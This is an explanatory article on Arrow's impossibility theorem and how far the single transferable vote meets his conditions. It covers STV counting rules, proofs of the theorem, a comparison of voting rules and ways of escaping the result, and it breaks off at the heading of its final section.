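# Arrow's social welfare functions and the single transferable vote: which of his conditions STV meets

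## What is a social welfare function, and how does an STV count work?

The single transferable vote (STV) is a system for electing several people at once. Each voter has one vote and ranks the candidates in order of preference. The vote counts first for the voter's favourite, and passes down the ballot if the favourite is eliminated or has more votes than needed to win a seat. Ireland has used STV since the foundation of the state. According to The Irish Times' *Proportional representation* (2024), it uses STV for general, local and European Parliament elections, with four European seats in Dublin and five in each of the country's two other constituencies; Malta and Northern Ireland also use STV. *What is the Single Transferable Vote?*, a guide by the British campaign group Make Votes Matter, adds the Australian Senate, Scottish councils and some Australian state chambers. The ACE Project,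 an online reference on elections, adds some local authorities in New Zealand.

In his theory of collective choice, the economist Kenneth Arrow also started with a ranking from each person, but he wanted to know which procedures turn those rankings into one ranking for the whole group. He set out a few conditions that any such procedure ought to meet, and he argued in 1950 that no procedure meets them all when there are three or more alternatives.

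Arrow's conditions are about collective rankings, and STV elects several people, so it is not obvious that the conditions apply to it. Arrow thought that his result did. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he denied that "any scheme of proportional representation, no matter how complicated" would remove the difficulty, and STV is such a scheme. But he did not show how a count that fills several seats yields a ranking of the candidates, and without that ranking the conditions cannot be tested. Much therefore depends on exactly what he defined.

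### Orderings, profiles and social welfare functions

Arrow begins with one person choosing among alternatives. The person compares them two at a time, and Arrow writes x R y when the person either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. He assumes two things about R:

- Axiom I: for all x and y, x R y or y R x.
- Axiom II: for all x, y and z, if x R y and y R z, then x R z.

Axiom I makes R complete, meaning that the person can compare any two alternatives. The "or" is inclusive, so x R y and y R x can both hold. Axiom II makes R transitive, which rules out preferences that run in a circle. Arrow calls a relation with both properties a weak ordering, or simply an ordering. "Weak" means that ties may occur. Strict preference, x P y, is defined to mean that y R x is false, and indifference, x I y, is defined to mean that x R y and y R x are both true.

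A profile is a list of such orderings, one for each voter, written (R₁, …, Rₙ) for n voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), three alternatives allow 13 weak orderings, so three voters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Neither a profile nor an STV ballot records how strongly voters feel, so a voter who slightly prefers a to b and a voter who dreads b can submit the same ordering. Arrow left intensity out because he held that it cannot be meaningfully compared between people.

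A social welfare function, in Arrow's Definition 3, is a process or rule that assigns a social ordering R to each set of individual orderings R₁, …, Rₙ. The social ordering must satisfy Axioms I and II, just as each voter's ranking does. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c in the orders abc, bca and cab, and the majority decides each pair. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majority's preferences form a cycle rather than an ordering, so pairwise majority voting is not a social welfare function if voters can hold such rankings.

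An election needs only a winner, but Arrow asked for a whole ordering because he had in mind a community that chooses repeatedly, with some of the alternatives missing each time. Once the community has ranked every alternative, it can choose the highest-ranked member of whatever set S is available. The choice from S, written C(S), consists of the alternatives in S that rank at least as high in the social ordering as everything else in S. A social welfare function therefore gives an answer for every possible shortlist.

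A social choice function assigns to each profile a winner, or a set of tied winners, but does not rank the rest. We can get a social choice function from any social welfare function by taking the top of its ranking. Turning a social choice function into a social welfare function requires a further decision about how to rank the losers, which the profile and the winner do not determine.

STV with one seat to fill is a social choice function, provided that the rules settle ties. With several seats, it elects a committee, a set of k candidates who win together. Two candidates on the same committee have not tied in Arrow's sense, because Arrow stipulates that his alternatives are mutually exclusive. Candidates for a single seat meet that condition, as do whole committees, but individual candidates for several seats do not. Anyone applying Arrow's conditions to a multi-seat election therefore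 has to decide whether "x" and "y" stand for people or for committees.

### The five conditions of 1950

Arrow stated his conditions for two voters and three alternatives to keep the proof short, and added that the result holds for any number of voters. Below, there are n voters. The function assigns the social ordering R to the profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) and the social ordering R′ to another profile (R′₁, …, R′ₙ).

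Condition 1 requires the function's domain to include every admissible profile, so that each one yields a social ordering. A profile is admissible if it is compatible with what is known beforehand about people's preferences. If everybody is known to care only about their own consumption, for example, the function need not handle someone who would rather consume less. Arrow's theorem also assumes that there are at least three alternatives that people may order in any way.

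Condition 2 is positive association, which voting theorists usually call monotonicity. If x rises or stays in place in every voter's ranking, and the voters don't reorder the other alternatives, then any alternative that ranked socially below x must still rank below it. In symbols, suppose that for every voter i and all u, v other than x, u R′ᵢ v holds exactly when u Rᵢ v does, and that for every y, x Rᵢ y implies x R′ᵢ y and x Pᵢ y implies x P′ᵢ y. Then x P y implies x P′ y. Arrow's reason is that a measure of social welfare should respond to people's wishes in the right direction.

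Condition 3, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), causes STV the most trouble. It says that if every voter i orders the alternatives in a set S the same way in two profiles, so that x Rᵢ y holds exactly when x R′ᵢ y does for all x, y in S, then society chooses the same alternatives from S under both profiles, that is, C(S) = C′(S). Textbooks now prefer a pairwise wording, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses. If every voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, then the two social orderings also agree about x and y. The two wordings are equivalent for a social welfare function. Taking S to be {x, y} gives the pairwise wording, and the pairwise wording implies the original because an ordering of S consists of pairwise comparisons, so fixing every pair fixes the best members of S. Ordering x and y the same way includes ties, so if a voter goes from indifference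 between x and y to preferring x, the condition does not constrain how society ranks x and y.

Arrow motivated Condition 3 with a candidate who dies after the poll. He argued that the officials should strike the dead candidate's name from every ballot and use the remaining rankings; otherwise the result would depend on whether the death came before or after polling day. He then gave an example using the points system common in clubs. Three voters rank four candidates, who receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of rank. Two voters choose the order x, y, z, w and one chooses z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, against 8 for z, 7 for y and 5 for w. If y, who ranks below x on every ballot, is removed and the ballots are recounted with 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie on 7.

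This example does not quite match the condition, because striking out y shortens the list of candidates, whereas Condition 3 compares two profiles over the same list. The encyclopedia describes a long dispute about this mismatch. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with another one, and Bordes and Tideman took the contrary view in 1991. A small change turns the club election into a true violation. Suppose all four candidates stay and the first two voters move y to the bottom, so that they vote x, z, w, y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, x still has 10, but z now has 10 as well. No voter has changed how they rank x against z, yet the social ranking has gone from x above z to a tie.

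IIA proper and the removal form of independence are different conditions. Under IIA proper, the list of alternatives stays fixed, but voters may change their minds about other alternatives. The removal form concerns whether the winners stay the same when a losing candidate is removed from every ballot.

Condition 4 is that the function is not imposed. For every pair of distinct alternatives x and y, some profile must lead to x P y. Otherwise, for some pair, society could not prefer x to y even if every member did.

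Condition 5, non-dictatorship, rules out any voter i for whom x Pᵢ y implies x P y, for all x and y, whatever orderings the others have. The definition requires only that the social ranking match the dictator's strict preferences, so other people may still decide between alternatives that the dictator ranks equally, and the dictator need not have any power. In the encyclopedia's example, a committee of three votes by majority, and one member always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. That member is always on the winning side and so meets the definition of a dictator, though he leads nobody. Such a case requires a restricted domain, because if any profile can occur, a dictator must also win when everybody else disagrees.

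### Blau's correction and the shorter list of 1963

Arrow's 1950 theorem contained a mistake, caused by the loose wording of the domain condition. Julian Blau published the correction in 1957. Eichinger (2009), in the lecture slides *“A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare” (1950)*, quotes Blau: "This theorem is in fact false in general, as a counterexample shows."

Arrow had required only that people be free to order one set of three alternatives in any way. Preferences over further alternatives could therefore be restricted, and Blau used this in an example. It has four alternatives, here p, q, r and s, and at least three people, one of whom he names Glutton. People may put p, q and r in any order, but they must rank all three above s or all three below it. Glutton always disagrees with everyone else about s, so if he puts it first they put it last, and vice versa. The social ordering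 follows Glutton's order of p, q and r, and places s where the others place it.

This function meets all of Arrow's conditions. It always yields an ordering. Glutton is not a dictator, because he loses every time on s, and nobody else is one, because Glutton decides the order of p, q and r. The social order of any two alternatives depends only on how people order those two, and either order can come about. Positive association also holds. Nobody can move s from the bottom to the top without some other voter lowering it, because Glutton must always move it the opposite way, so no change in the position of s triggers the condition.

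Arrow proved his theorem for exactly three alternatives and thought it obvious that if no function can order three, none can order more. That step is wrong because the proof shows only that one person dictates over those three. If a fourth alternative, s, is added, that person can dictate over the original three, p, q and r, but lose every dispute about s, and so not meet the definition of a dictator.

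Blau repaired Arrow's theorem by requiring a social ordering for every logically possible profile. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted Blau's criticism but objected that the revised theorem rests on much stronger assumptions and so loses practical significance. He set out to show that the essence of Arrow's argument survives without those assumptions. His objection is fair in welfare economics, where we may know in advance that people prefer more bread to less, but it carries less weight in an election, where voters can rank the candidates in any order.

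Arrow took the correction in and restated his conditions in 1963, in the second edition of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. The list has since settled into this form:

- Unrestricted domain: the function assigns a social ordering to every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of weak orderings of the alternatives.
- Weak Pareto: if x Pᵢ y for every voter i, then x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter orders x and y in the same way in two profiles, then R and R′ order x and y in the same way.
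- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter d such that, for all x and y and every profile, x P_d y implies x P y.

Arrow's definition of a social welfare function requires the output to be an ordering. Many modern presentations, including the encyclopedia's, list this requirement as a fifth condition so that one can study what happens without it.

Weak Pareto, which requires society to prefer x to y whenever every voter does, has replaced positive association and non-imposition. In 1950 Arrow had already derived it from the older conditions. Suppose that every voter prefers x to y. By non-imposition, there is some profile, perhaps a different one, in which society ranks x above y. If we raise x to the top of every ranking in that profile, positive association keeps x socially above y. Every voter now prefers x to y, as in the original profile, so by independence society must prefer x to y there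 too. Blau showed that weak Pareto and non-imposition are equivalent given an unrestricted domain, positive association and independence.

The 1963 version of Arrow's theorem is stronger because it also applies to rules that violate positive association, meaning that a candidate can lose by gaining support.

### How an STV count works

Tideman (1995), in *The Single Transferable Vote*, describes STV as an evolving family of counting rules with a common core. The count begins with the quota, the number of votes that secures a seat. The returning officer, who is the official in charge, sets aside the invalid papers and sorts the others by first preference. With n valid ballots and k seats, the usual figure is the Droop quota:

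q = ⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ + 1

The brackets mean "drop any fraction". The Electoral Management Board for Scotland's *How STV Works Factsheet* gives the example of a ward with three seats and 2,931 ballot papers, of which officials reject 43. That leaves 2,888 valid papers, and 2,888/4 + 1 = 723. As Tideman points out, the formula gives the smallest whole number of votes that no more than k candidates can reach. Four candidates with 723 votes each would need 2,892 valid papers, four more than the ward has.

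An earlier, higher quota was n/k with any fraction dropped. Carl Andrae, a Danish mathematician and politician, devised it in 1855, and Thomas Hare, a London barrister, reinvented Andrae's system and publicised it in 1857. Another barrister, H. R. Droop, proposed the lower quota in 1868. Tideman illustrates the reason with an example of 100 voters electing three candidates from two Democrats, D and E, and two Republicans, R and S. Of the 47 voters who rank both Democrats above both Republicans, 24 put D first and 23 put E first. The other 53 rank both Republicans above both Democrats, 32 with R first and 21 with S first. Hare's quota is 33, and no candidate reaches it. S has the fewest votes and is eliminated, and the Democrats win two of the three seats with the support of a minority of voters. Droop's quota is 26. R exceeds it by 6, those 6 votes pass to S, and S wins with 27, so the majority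 gets two seats.

After setting the quota, the returning officer declares every candidate who has reached it elected. A candidate's votes above the quota are their surplus. In the Scottish ward, candidate A has 998 first preferences, a surplus of 275, which goes to the next choices of the people who voted for A. Under a fractional rule, all 998 papers are transferred, each at a value of 275/998, or about 0.276 of a vote. Each paper goes to the next candidate listed on it who has not already been elected or eliminated.

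Under the Irish Statute Book's *Electoral Act, 1992* (1992), when seats remain and there is no surplus to transfer, the returning officer excludes the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers each of that candidate's papers to its next available preference. Papers that list no further candidate drop out of the count. If a transfer brings a candidate up to the quota, that candidate wins a seat, the returning officer transfers any new surplus, and the process repeats.

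The last seats often go to candidates who never reach the quota. Under section 124 in the Irish Statute Book, when as many candidates remain as there are empty seats, all of them win. The section also provides that when one seat is left, a candidate wins it at once if they have more votes than all the remaining rivals combined plus any untransferred surplus.

When k = 1, the quota is a bare majority, and surpluses do not matter because the count ends as soon as a candidate reaches the quota. STV then reduces to repeatedly excluding the last-placed candidate, which is instant-runoff voting, also known as the alternative vote.

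Versions of STV differ mainly in how they transfer a surplus. Some transfer a fraction of every paper, some transfer a sample of whole papers, and some use Meek's method, a computer count in which elected candidates keep receiving transfers. Ireland transfers whole papers in its general elections. The returning officer sorts the papers by next preference and takes a number from each pile in proportion to its size. Under section 121 in the Irish Statute Book, the officer takes the papers that were filed last. Papers in the same pile may have different later preferences, so the order of filing can affect a later transfer. Cambridge, Massachusetts, picks whole votes at random, according to the Proportional Representation Foundation's *STV PR in Practice*.

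Brian Meek's 1969 proposal gives every elected candidate a "keep value" between 0 and 1, the share of each incoming vote that the candidate retains. Candidates still in the running have a keep value of 1, and excluded candidates have 0. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the keep values of the first three names on a ballot, the ballot gives f₁ of a vote to the first, (1 − f₁)f₂ to the second and (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)f₃ to the third. The computer adjusts the values until each elected candidate holds exactly a quota. Under New Zealand's *Local Electoral Regulations 2001*, the quota also falls as ballots run out of names. Officials subtract the non-transferable votes from the total, divide by the number of seats plus one, and add a billionth of a vote. New Zealand was the first country to adopt Meek's method for public elections (Todd, *STV in New Zealand*).

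The version of STV used can decide who wins a seat. Tideman constructs an election with 80 voters, three seats, a quota of 20 and five candidates, R, S, T, U and V. R has 40 first preferences, all with S second. S has 18 first preferences, so R's surplus of 20 takes S to 38. Under the older fractional rules, S's surplus is then transferred using only the papers that came from R. Of those 40 papers, 25 name V next and 15 name T, and V wins the third seat. Under Meek's method, the 18 voters who put S first also have part of their votes transferred, and these go to T and U. U is now last and is eliminated, U's votes move to T, and T wins the third seat instead of V. Anyone stating a theorem about STV therefore has to show that it holds for all versions or say which one it covers.

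### One profile, counted for one seat and for two

Let 100 voters rank three candidates, a, b and c:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | a | c | b |
| 29 | b | c | a |
| 27 | c | b | a |

Each line gives a strict ordering, so this is a profile in Arrow's sense. For example, a voter in the group of 44 has a P c and c P b, and so a P b by transitivity.

Suppose first that there is one seat. The quota is ⌊100/2⌋ + 1 = 51. On first preferences a has 44 votes, b has 29 and c has 27, so nobody reaches the quota. Candidate c has the fewest votes and is eliminated. All 27 of c's ballots rank b next, so b passes the quota and beats a by 56 to 44.

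If the same ballots are used to fill two seats, the quota is ⌊100/3⌋ + 1 = 34. Candidate a reaches it immediately with 44 votes, a surplus of 10. All 44 of a's ballots rank c next, so the whole surplus goes to c; under a fractional rule, each ballot transfers 10/44 of a vote. This raises c from 27 to 37, above the quota, while b stays at 29, so a and c are elected.

| Candidate | First preferences | One seat, quota 51, after c goes out | Two seats, quota 34, after a's surplus moves |
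|---|---|---|---|
| a | 44 | 44 | 34, elected |
| b | 29 | 56, elected | 29 |
| c | 27 | out | 37, elected |

The version of STV makes no difference to either result. Everyone who votes for a has the same second choice, so transferring all 44 papers at a fraction of their value has the same effect as transferring any ten at full value. Meek's method, with a quota just above 33.3, transfers about 10.7 votes from a to c and elects the same two candidates. These voters elect b when there is one seat and everyone except b when there are two, so it is hard to see where b would stand in a collective ranking.

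## Why can no rule meet all of Arrow's conditions?

Arrow's theorem, in its 1963 form, concerns elections with at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, at least two. No social welfare function for such an election meets all four of his conditions: unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship. Most proofs show, equivalently, that any social welfare function that meets the first three has a dictator.

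Arrow's conditions conflict only when there are three or more alternatives. With two, majority voting meets them all. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule that always picks a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and never makes an alternative lose by gaining support.

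### Eight rules for three voters

The simplest example of the conflict among Arrow's conditions is the majority cycle produced by the ballots abc, bca and cab. Pairwise majority voting meets all of his conditions except transitivity, which is why *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) starts from it. Perhaps another way of deciding each pair would avoid the cycle.

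D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, checked every rule for three voters who rank three alternatives without ties. Each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles and more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways to assign a collective ranking to each of them. Independence eliminates nearly all of these, since the collective order of a and b may depend only on which voters prefer a to b. Weak Pareto settles the pairs on which all three voters agree, leaving only those on which one voter disagrees with the other two.

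If voter 1 wins alone against the other two voters on one pair of alternatives, transitivity makes voter 1 win alone on every pair. Suppose voter 1 prefers a to b, the others prefer b to a, and the rule ranks a above b. Now let voter 1 vote abc and the others bca. Society ranks a above b by assumption and b above c because everyone does, so it must rank a above c. Only voter 1 prefers a to c, so voter 1 also wins alone on that pair. Similar steps show that voter 1 wins alone on every other pair. The whole rule therefore depends on one yes-or-no question for each of the three voters, whether that voter wins alone against the other two, which gives eight rules.

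| Voters who win alone | Number of such rules | Effect | Ballots that produce a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Majority rule | abc, bca, cab |
| All three | 1 | Minority rule | abc, bca, cab |
| Exactly two | 3 | Society reverses the remaining voter's wishes unless all three agree | If voters 2 and 3 win alone: cba, bca, cab |
| Exactly one | 3 | That voter is a dictator | None |

To check the third row, suppose that voters 2 and 3 each win alone and voter 1 does not. With the ballots cba, bca and cab, only voter 3 prefers a to b, so a goes above b. Only voter 2 prefers b to c, so b goes above c. But all three prefer c to a, so weak Pareto puts c above a, which completes a cycle. Only the three dictatorships never produce a cycle.

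With four voters, 128 rules meet independence and weak Pareto, and with five voters 32,768 do. D'Antoni therefore gives a general proof, which finds a profile that produces a cycle for each rule except the dictatorships. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* goes further and proves that some profile gives a cycle through all the alternatives, however many there are.

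### The pivotal voter

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) covers any finite number of voters and allows ties on the ballots. Geanakoplos assumes that a social welfare function meets unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence. In the four steps of his first proof, he shows that some voter can single-handedly lift one alternative from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top, and that this voter is a dictator.

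Step 1. Let b be any alternative. If every ballot ranks b at the very top or the very bottom, the social ranking must also put it at the very top or the very bottom, even if the ballots split evenly. Suppose it does not. Then, because there are at least three alternatives, there are two others, a and c, with a R b and b R c. On every ballot where c is not already above a, we move c to just above a. Unrestricted domain ensures that the function still gives a result. Since b is at one end of every ballot, these moves don't change any voter's order of a and b or of b and c. By independence, the social ranking still has a R b and b R c, so transitivity gives a R c. But every voter now prefers c to a, so weak Pareto gives c P a, which contradicts a R c.

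Step 2 starts with b at the bottom of every ballot, so weak Pareto puts it at the bottom of the collective ranking. One at a time, the voters move b to the top of their ballots, changing nothing else. Once they have all done so, weak Pareto puts b at the top of the collective ranking. Since there are finitely many voters, there is a first voter, v, whose change moves b off the bottom of the collective ranking, and by step 1 it jumps straight to the top. Society therefore ranks b last in Before, the profile just before v's change, and first in After, the profile just after it.

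Step 3. Voter v dictates the order of any two alternatives other than b. Take a and c, and let v rank a above b and b above c. Voters who moved b earlier than v keep it at the top, those due to move it later keep it at the bottom, and all of them order a and c in any way. Every ballot orders a and b as it did in Before, where society ranked b last, so independence gives a P b. Every ballot orders b and c as it did in After, where society ranked b first, so independence gives b P c. By transitivity, a P c. The other voters could order a and c in any way, so by independence society ranks a above c whenever v does.

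Step 4 shows that v also dictates pairs that include b, such as a and b. For a third alternative c, repeating the first three steps with c in place of b produces a voter who dictates every pair that does not include c, including a and b. Only v's ballot differs between Before and After, yet society ranks a above b in Before and b above a in After, so this dictator must be v. The same argument works for every a, so v dictates every pair.

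The majority cycle reappears in this proof. Under majority rule with three voters, v is voter 2, because b needs two supporters to rise. The ballots in step 3 can then be bca, abc and cab. Majorities rank a above b and b above c, so a transitive ordering must rank a above c, although only voter 2 prefers a to c. Majority rule instead ranks c above a, which violates transitivity.

### Decisive groups

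*A Straightforward Proof of Arrow's Theorem* (Fey, 2014) distinguishes pivotal-voter proofs, which go back to Salvador Barberà in 1980, from Arrow's original approach. Arrow showed that the groups of voters with power could shrink to a single person. Fey combines the two approaches by finding a voter who is pivotal on one pair of alternatives and extending that voter's power to all other pairs.

A group is decisive if, for every x and y, society ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do. Weak Pareto makes the whole electorate decisive. The argument that spread voter 1's win from pair to pair also shows that a group is decisive if society adopts its ranking of one pair when everyone else ranks that pair the other way. Grossi calls his version of this argument the contagion lemma.

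For any group G, either G or the rest of the electorate is decisive. Suppose everyone in G votes abc and everyone else votes bca. If society ranks a at least as high as b, it must rank a above c, because all voters prefer b to c. Only G prefers a to c, so G is decisive. Otherwise, society ranks b above a, which only the rest prefer, so the rest are decisive.

If groups G and H are both decisive, so is the group of voters who belong to both. Let those voters vote abc, let the other members of G vote cab and the other members of H bca, and let everybody else vote cba. All of G prefer a to b and all of H prefer b to c, so society ranks a above c. Only the voters in both groups prefer a to c, so together they are decisive. There must be at least one such voter, or society would rank a above c when everyone prefers c to a.

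With finitely many voters, the overlap of all the decisive groups is itself decisive, and every decisive group contains it. If the overlap had more than one member, and i were one of them, then either i alone or everyone except i would be decisive. But neither of those groups contains the whole overlap, so it must be a single voter, who is a dictator.

This explains why majority rule must fail. Among three voters, voters 1 and 2 form a majority, and so do voters 2 and 3. If both majorities were decisive, voter 2 would have to be decisive alone, yet voters 1 and 3 can outvote voter 2. The proof also depends on the number of voters being finite. With infinitely many voters, the decisive groups can have no voter in common, and some functions then meet all the conditions without a dictator.

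### Which rules meet which conditions

Every familiar rule fails at least one condition, and we can learn a good deal about a rule from which one it fails. The table below has no column for unrestricted domain because all the rules in it give a result for every profile. It assumes at least three voters, at least three alternatives, and ballots without ties.

| Rule | Always an ordering? | Weak Pareto? | Independence? | No dictator? |
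|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed ranking | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity, with all other pairs tied | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plurality | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Borda | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Single-seat STV | Only if the rules also rank the losers | Yes, for the winner | No | Yes |

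Almost all the entries in the last column have the same explanation. If one voter ranks a first and b second, and everyone else ranks b first and a second, the only rules in the table that will place a above b are that voter's own dictatorship and a fixed ranking that happens to favour a. A fixed ranking has no dictator either, because any voter can disagree with it.

Dictatorship copies one voter's ballot, so it always gives an ordering. The dictator shares any preference that every voter holds, and the collective order of two alternatives depends only on the dictator's order of them. If ballots may contain ties, however, some rules that let the other voters break the dictator's ties violate independence, as *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) points out. Breaking the ties by adding up points is one example.

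A fixed ranking, such as alphabetical order, ignores the ballots. It meets independence because the order of any two candidates never changes. It fails weak Pareto because it ranks a above b even when everybody prefers b to a. Arrow associated such rules with the Platonic idea of a social good that exists apart from what people want.

Pairwise majority ranks each pair using only voters' preferences between those two candidates, and it respects unanimous preferences, but it can produce a cycle. The unanimity rule ranks a above b if every voter does, and ties them if voters disagree. It never produces a cycle of strict preferences, but its ties are not transitive. Suppose one voter submits abc and all the others submit cab. Then a ranks above b, b ties with c, and c ties with a. In an ordering, a would have to rank above c because a ranks above b and b ties with c.

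Arrow's 1950 proof for two voters ends with the same pair of ballots, abc and cab. He had first shown that society must be indifferent between two options whenever the voters rank them in opposite order, because otherwise one voter would be a dictator. With these ballots, society would have to both prefer a to c and be indifferent between them.

Plurality ranks candidates by first preferences. It fails weak Pareto because, if everyone votes cab, a and b tie on zero although everyone prefers a to b. It also fails independence. In the earlier count of 100 voters, 44 vote acb, 29 vote bca and 27 vote cba, so a leads b by 44 to 29. If the 27 cba voters move b above c, b leads a by 56 to 44, although nobody has changed their order of a and b.

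Under the Borda count, each voter gives more points to higher-placed candidates. If everyone ranks x above y, x gets more points than y from every ballot, so the rule meets weak Pareto. It fails independence, as the altered version of Arrow's club election showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has another example, with the same weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. One voter submits ABCD and two submit BACD, so B has 11 points and A has 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 and A wins, though every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

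The other two named rules are Condorcet rules, meaning they elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Copeland's rule ranks candidates by their number of head-to-head wins minus losses. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences among the voters, with a fixed method for breaking ties between rankings. Under both rules, if every voter prefers x to y, x finishes above y.

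Suppose two voters submit the ranking abc, three submit bca and two submit cab. Majorities prefer a to b by 4 to 3, and b to c and c to a by 5 to 2. The ranking bca agrees with 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 of the voters' pairwise preferences, more than any other ranking, so Kemeny's rule puts b above a. Copeland's rule ties all three candidates, each with one win and one loss. If every voter moves c to the bottom and keeps a and b in the same order, four voters have abc and three have bac, and both rules rank a above b. Each rule's ranking of a and b therefore depends on where voters place c.

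### What each relaxation allows

To avoid the theorem, we have to give up one of its assumptions. Arrow originally defended requiring an ordering by appealing to rational choice. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this transferred a property of individuals to groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow argued in 1963 that an ordering makes the choice independent of the path taken to it. In the majority cycle, the choice depends on the path. If the community compares a with b and b with c, and then compares the winners, it ends with a. If it starts by comparing a with c and b with c, it ends with b.

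Charles Plott showed in 1973 that path independence requires less than an ordering. It is enough that every pair of alternatives can be compared and that strict preference is transitive, even if ties are not. The unanimity rule meets this weaker requirement, so the theorem does not rule it out, but it leaves most disputed questions tied.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if only strict social preference has to be transitive and Arrow's other conditions stay, every possible rule is an oligarchy. A group of voters can make society prefer x to y whenever all its members do, and each member can veto any strict social preference that goes against their own. Under the unanimity rule everyone belongs to that group, and under a dictatorship only one person does. A rule that treats all voters equally must therefore give each of them a veto. *Classification aggregation* (2026) restates Gibbard's result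 for collective rankings that may leave some alternatives uncompared.

Letting a rule leave some pairs uncompared does not always avoid Arrow's result. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) gives a version in which the collective relation need not be complete or transitive, but strict preference must be negatively transitive: if a does not rank above b and b does not rank above c, then a does not rank above c. In this version, independence and weak Pareto still lead to a dictator.

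Giving up weak Pareto gains even less. In 1972, Robert Wilson replaced it with the much milder demand that no alternative should rank above another whatever the voters want. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* reports that one voter's preferences then always prevail or are always reversed. Wilson also has to exclude the rule that ties all the alternatives on every profile. The three-voter table shows where the reversed dictators come from. The rules there that reversed the remaining voter produced cycles only because weak Pareto prevented the reversal when all three voters agreed. Without that exception, society can reverse one voter's entire ballot, which always gives an ordering.

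Restricting the domain is more promising. In 1948 Duncan Black studied single-peaked preferences, where the candidates stand on a line, for example from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Black proved that, with an odd number of voters, pairwise majority then always gives an ordering, with the median voter's favourite first.

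The 100 ballots above are single-peaked on the line a, c, b, since nobody puts c last. Majorities prefer c to b by 71 to 29, c to a by 56 to 44, and b to a by 56 to 44, so there is no cycle and c comes first. If we line the voters up by their favourites in the order a, c, b, the middle two both favour c.

With an even number of voters, ties can still make the majority ranking intransitive. Suppose two voters cast the ballots cab and bca, which are single-peaked on the line b, c, a. Then a ties with b and b ties with c, yet both voters prefer c to a. Hervé Moulin's remedy is to add one fixed "phantom" ballot that is single-peaked on the same line. The number of ballots is then odd, so no two candidates tie. The rule still satisfies independence because the phantom ballot's order of any two candidates never changes.

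Black's result protects majority rule from cycles, but other rules can still fail on the same ballots. Plurality elects a from the 100 ballots, and single-seat STV elects b. The guarantee also holds only if voters happen to agree on how the candidates line up, because an election authority has no right to reject a ballot that does not fit the line.

Most practical voting rules give up independence, and people disagree about how much that matters. The political scientist Iain McLean argues that without independence, voting rules are grossly open to manipulation. In the encyclopedia's Borda example, the first voter gets A elected by ranking B insincerely low. Borda reportedly replied to such complaints that his scheme was for honest people.

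Gerry Mackie objected in a 2003 book that Arrow's independence condition treats too much as irrelevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But independence also forbids using their views on Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Arrow argued in 1963 that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable alternatives, but this argument does not apply to Nader, whom voters could choose. Mackie's objection is strong against excluding all such information, though it does not show that any particular use of it is fair.

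The *Social Choice* lecture notes give Kemeny's rule as an example of what is possible without independence. They add that finding its best ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large election.

The last way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to ask voters for more than a ranking. On a score ballot, a voter gives each candidate a number, and on an approval ballot, the voter marks each candidate as acceptable or not. If society ranks candidates by their totals, the order of a and b depends only on the marks that a and b receive.

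Adding up numbers assumes that one voter's points are worth the same as another's, and Arrow rejected that kind of comparison. Grades need only an agreed order, such as excellent, good, acceptable and poor. With an odd number of voters, society can rank candidates by their median grade. If three voters grade a as excellent, good and poor, and b as good, acceptable and acceptable, a's median is good and b's is acceptable, whatever the voters think of c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed it into a voting method called majority judgment.

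Grades avoid the impossibility only if they mean roughly the same thing to everyone. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Similarly, Amartya Sen had found in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not avoid the impossibility unless we can compare those strengths between people.

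Voters may also change their marks depending on who is running. Someone who always approves of the better half of the candidates may stop approving of b when a stronger candidate enters, which can change the order of a and b. Arrow came to accept that grading changes the problem, acknowledging in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover voters sorting candidates into classes such as "very good" and "bad".

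## Does an STV count produce a collective ordering?

Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn ballots into an ordering of the alternatives. An STV count produces one or more winners, so the theorem applies to STV only if we can also derive an ordering from the count. Deriving one is easy when there is a single seat to fill but much harder when there are several.

### One seat

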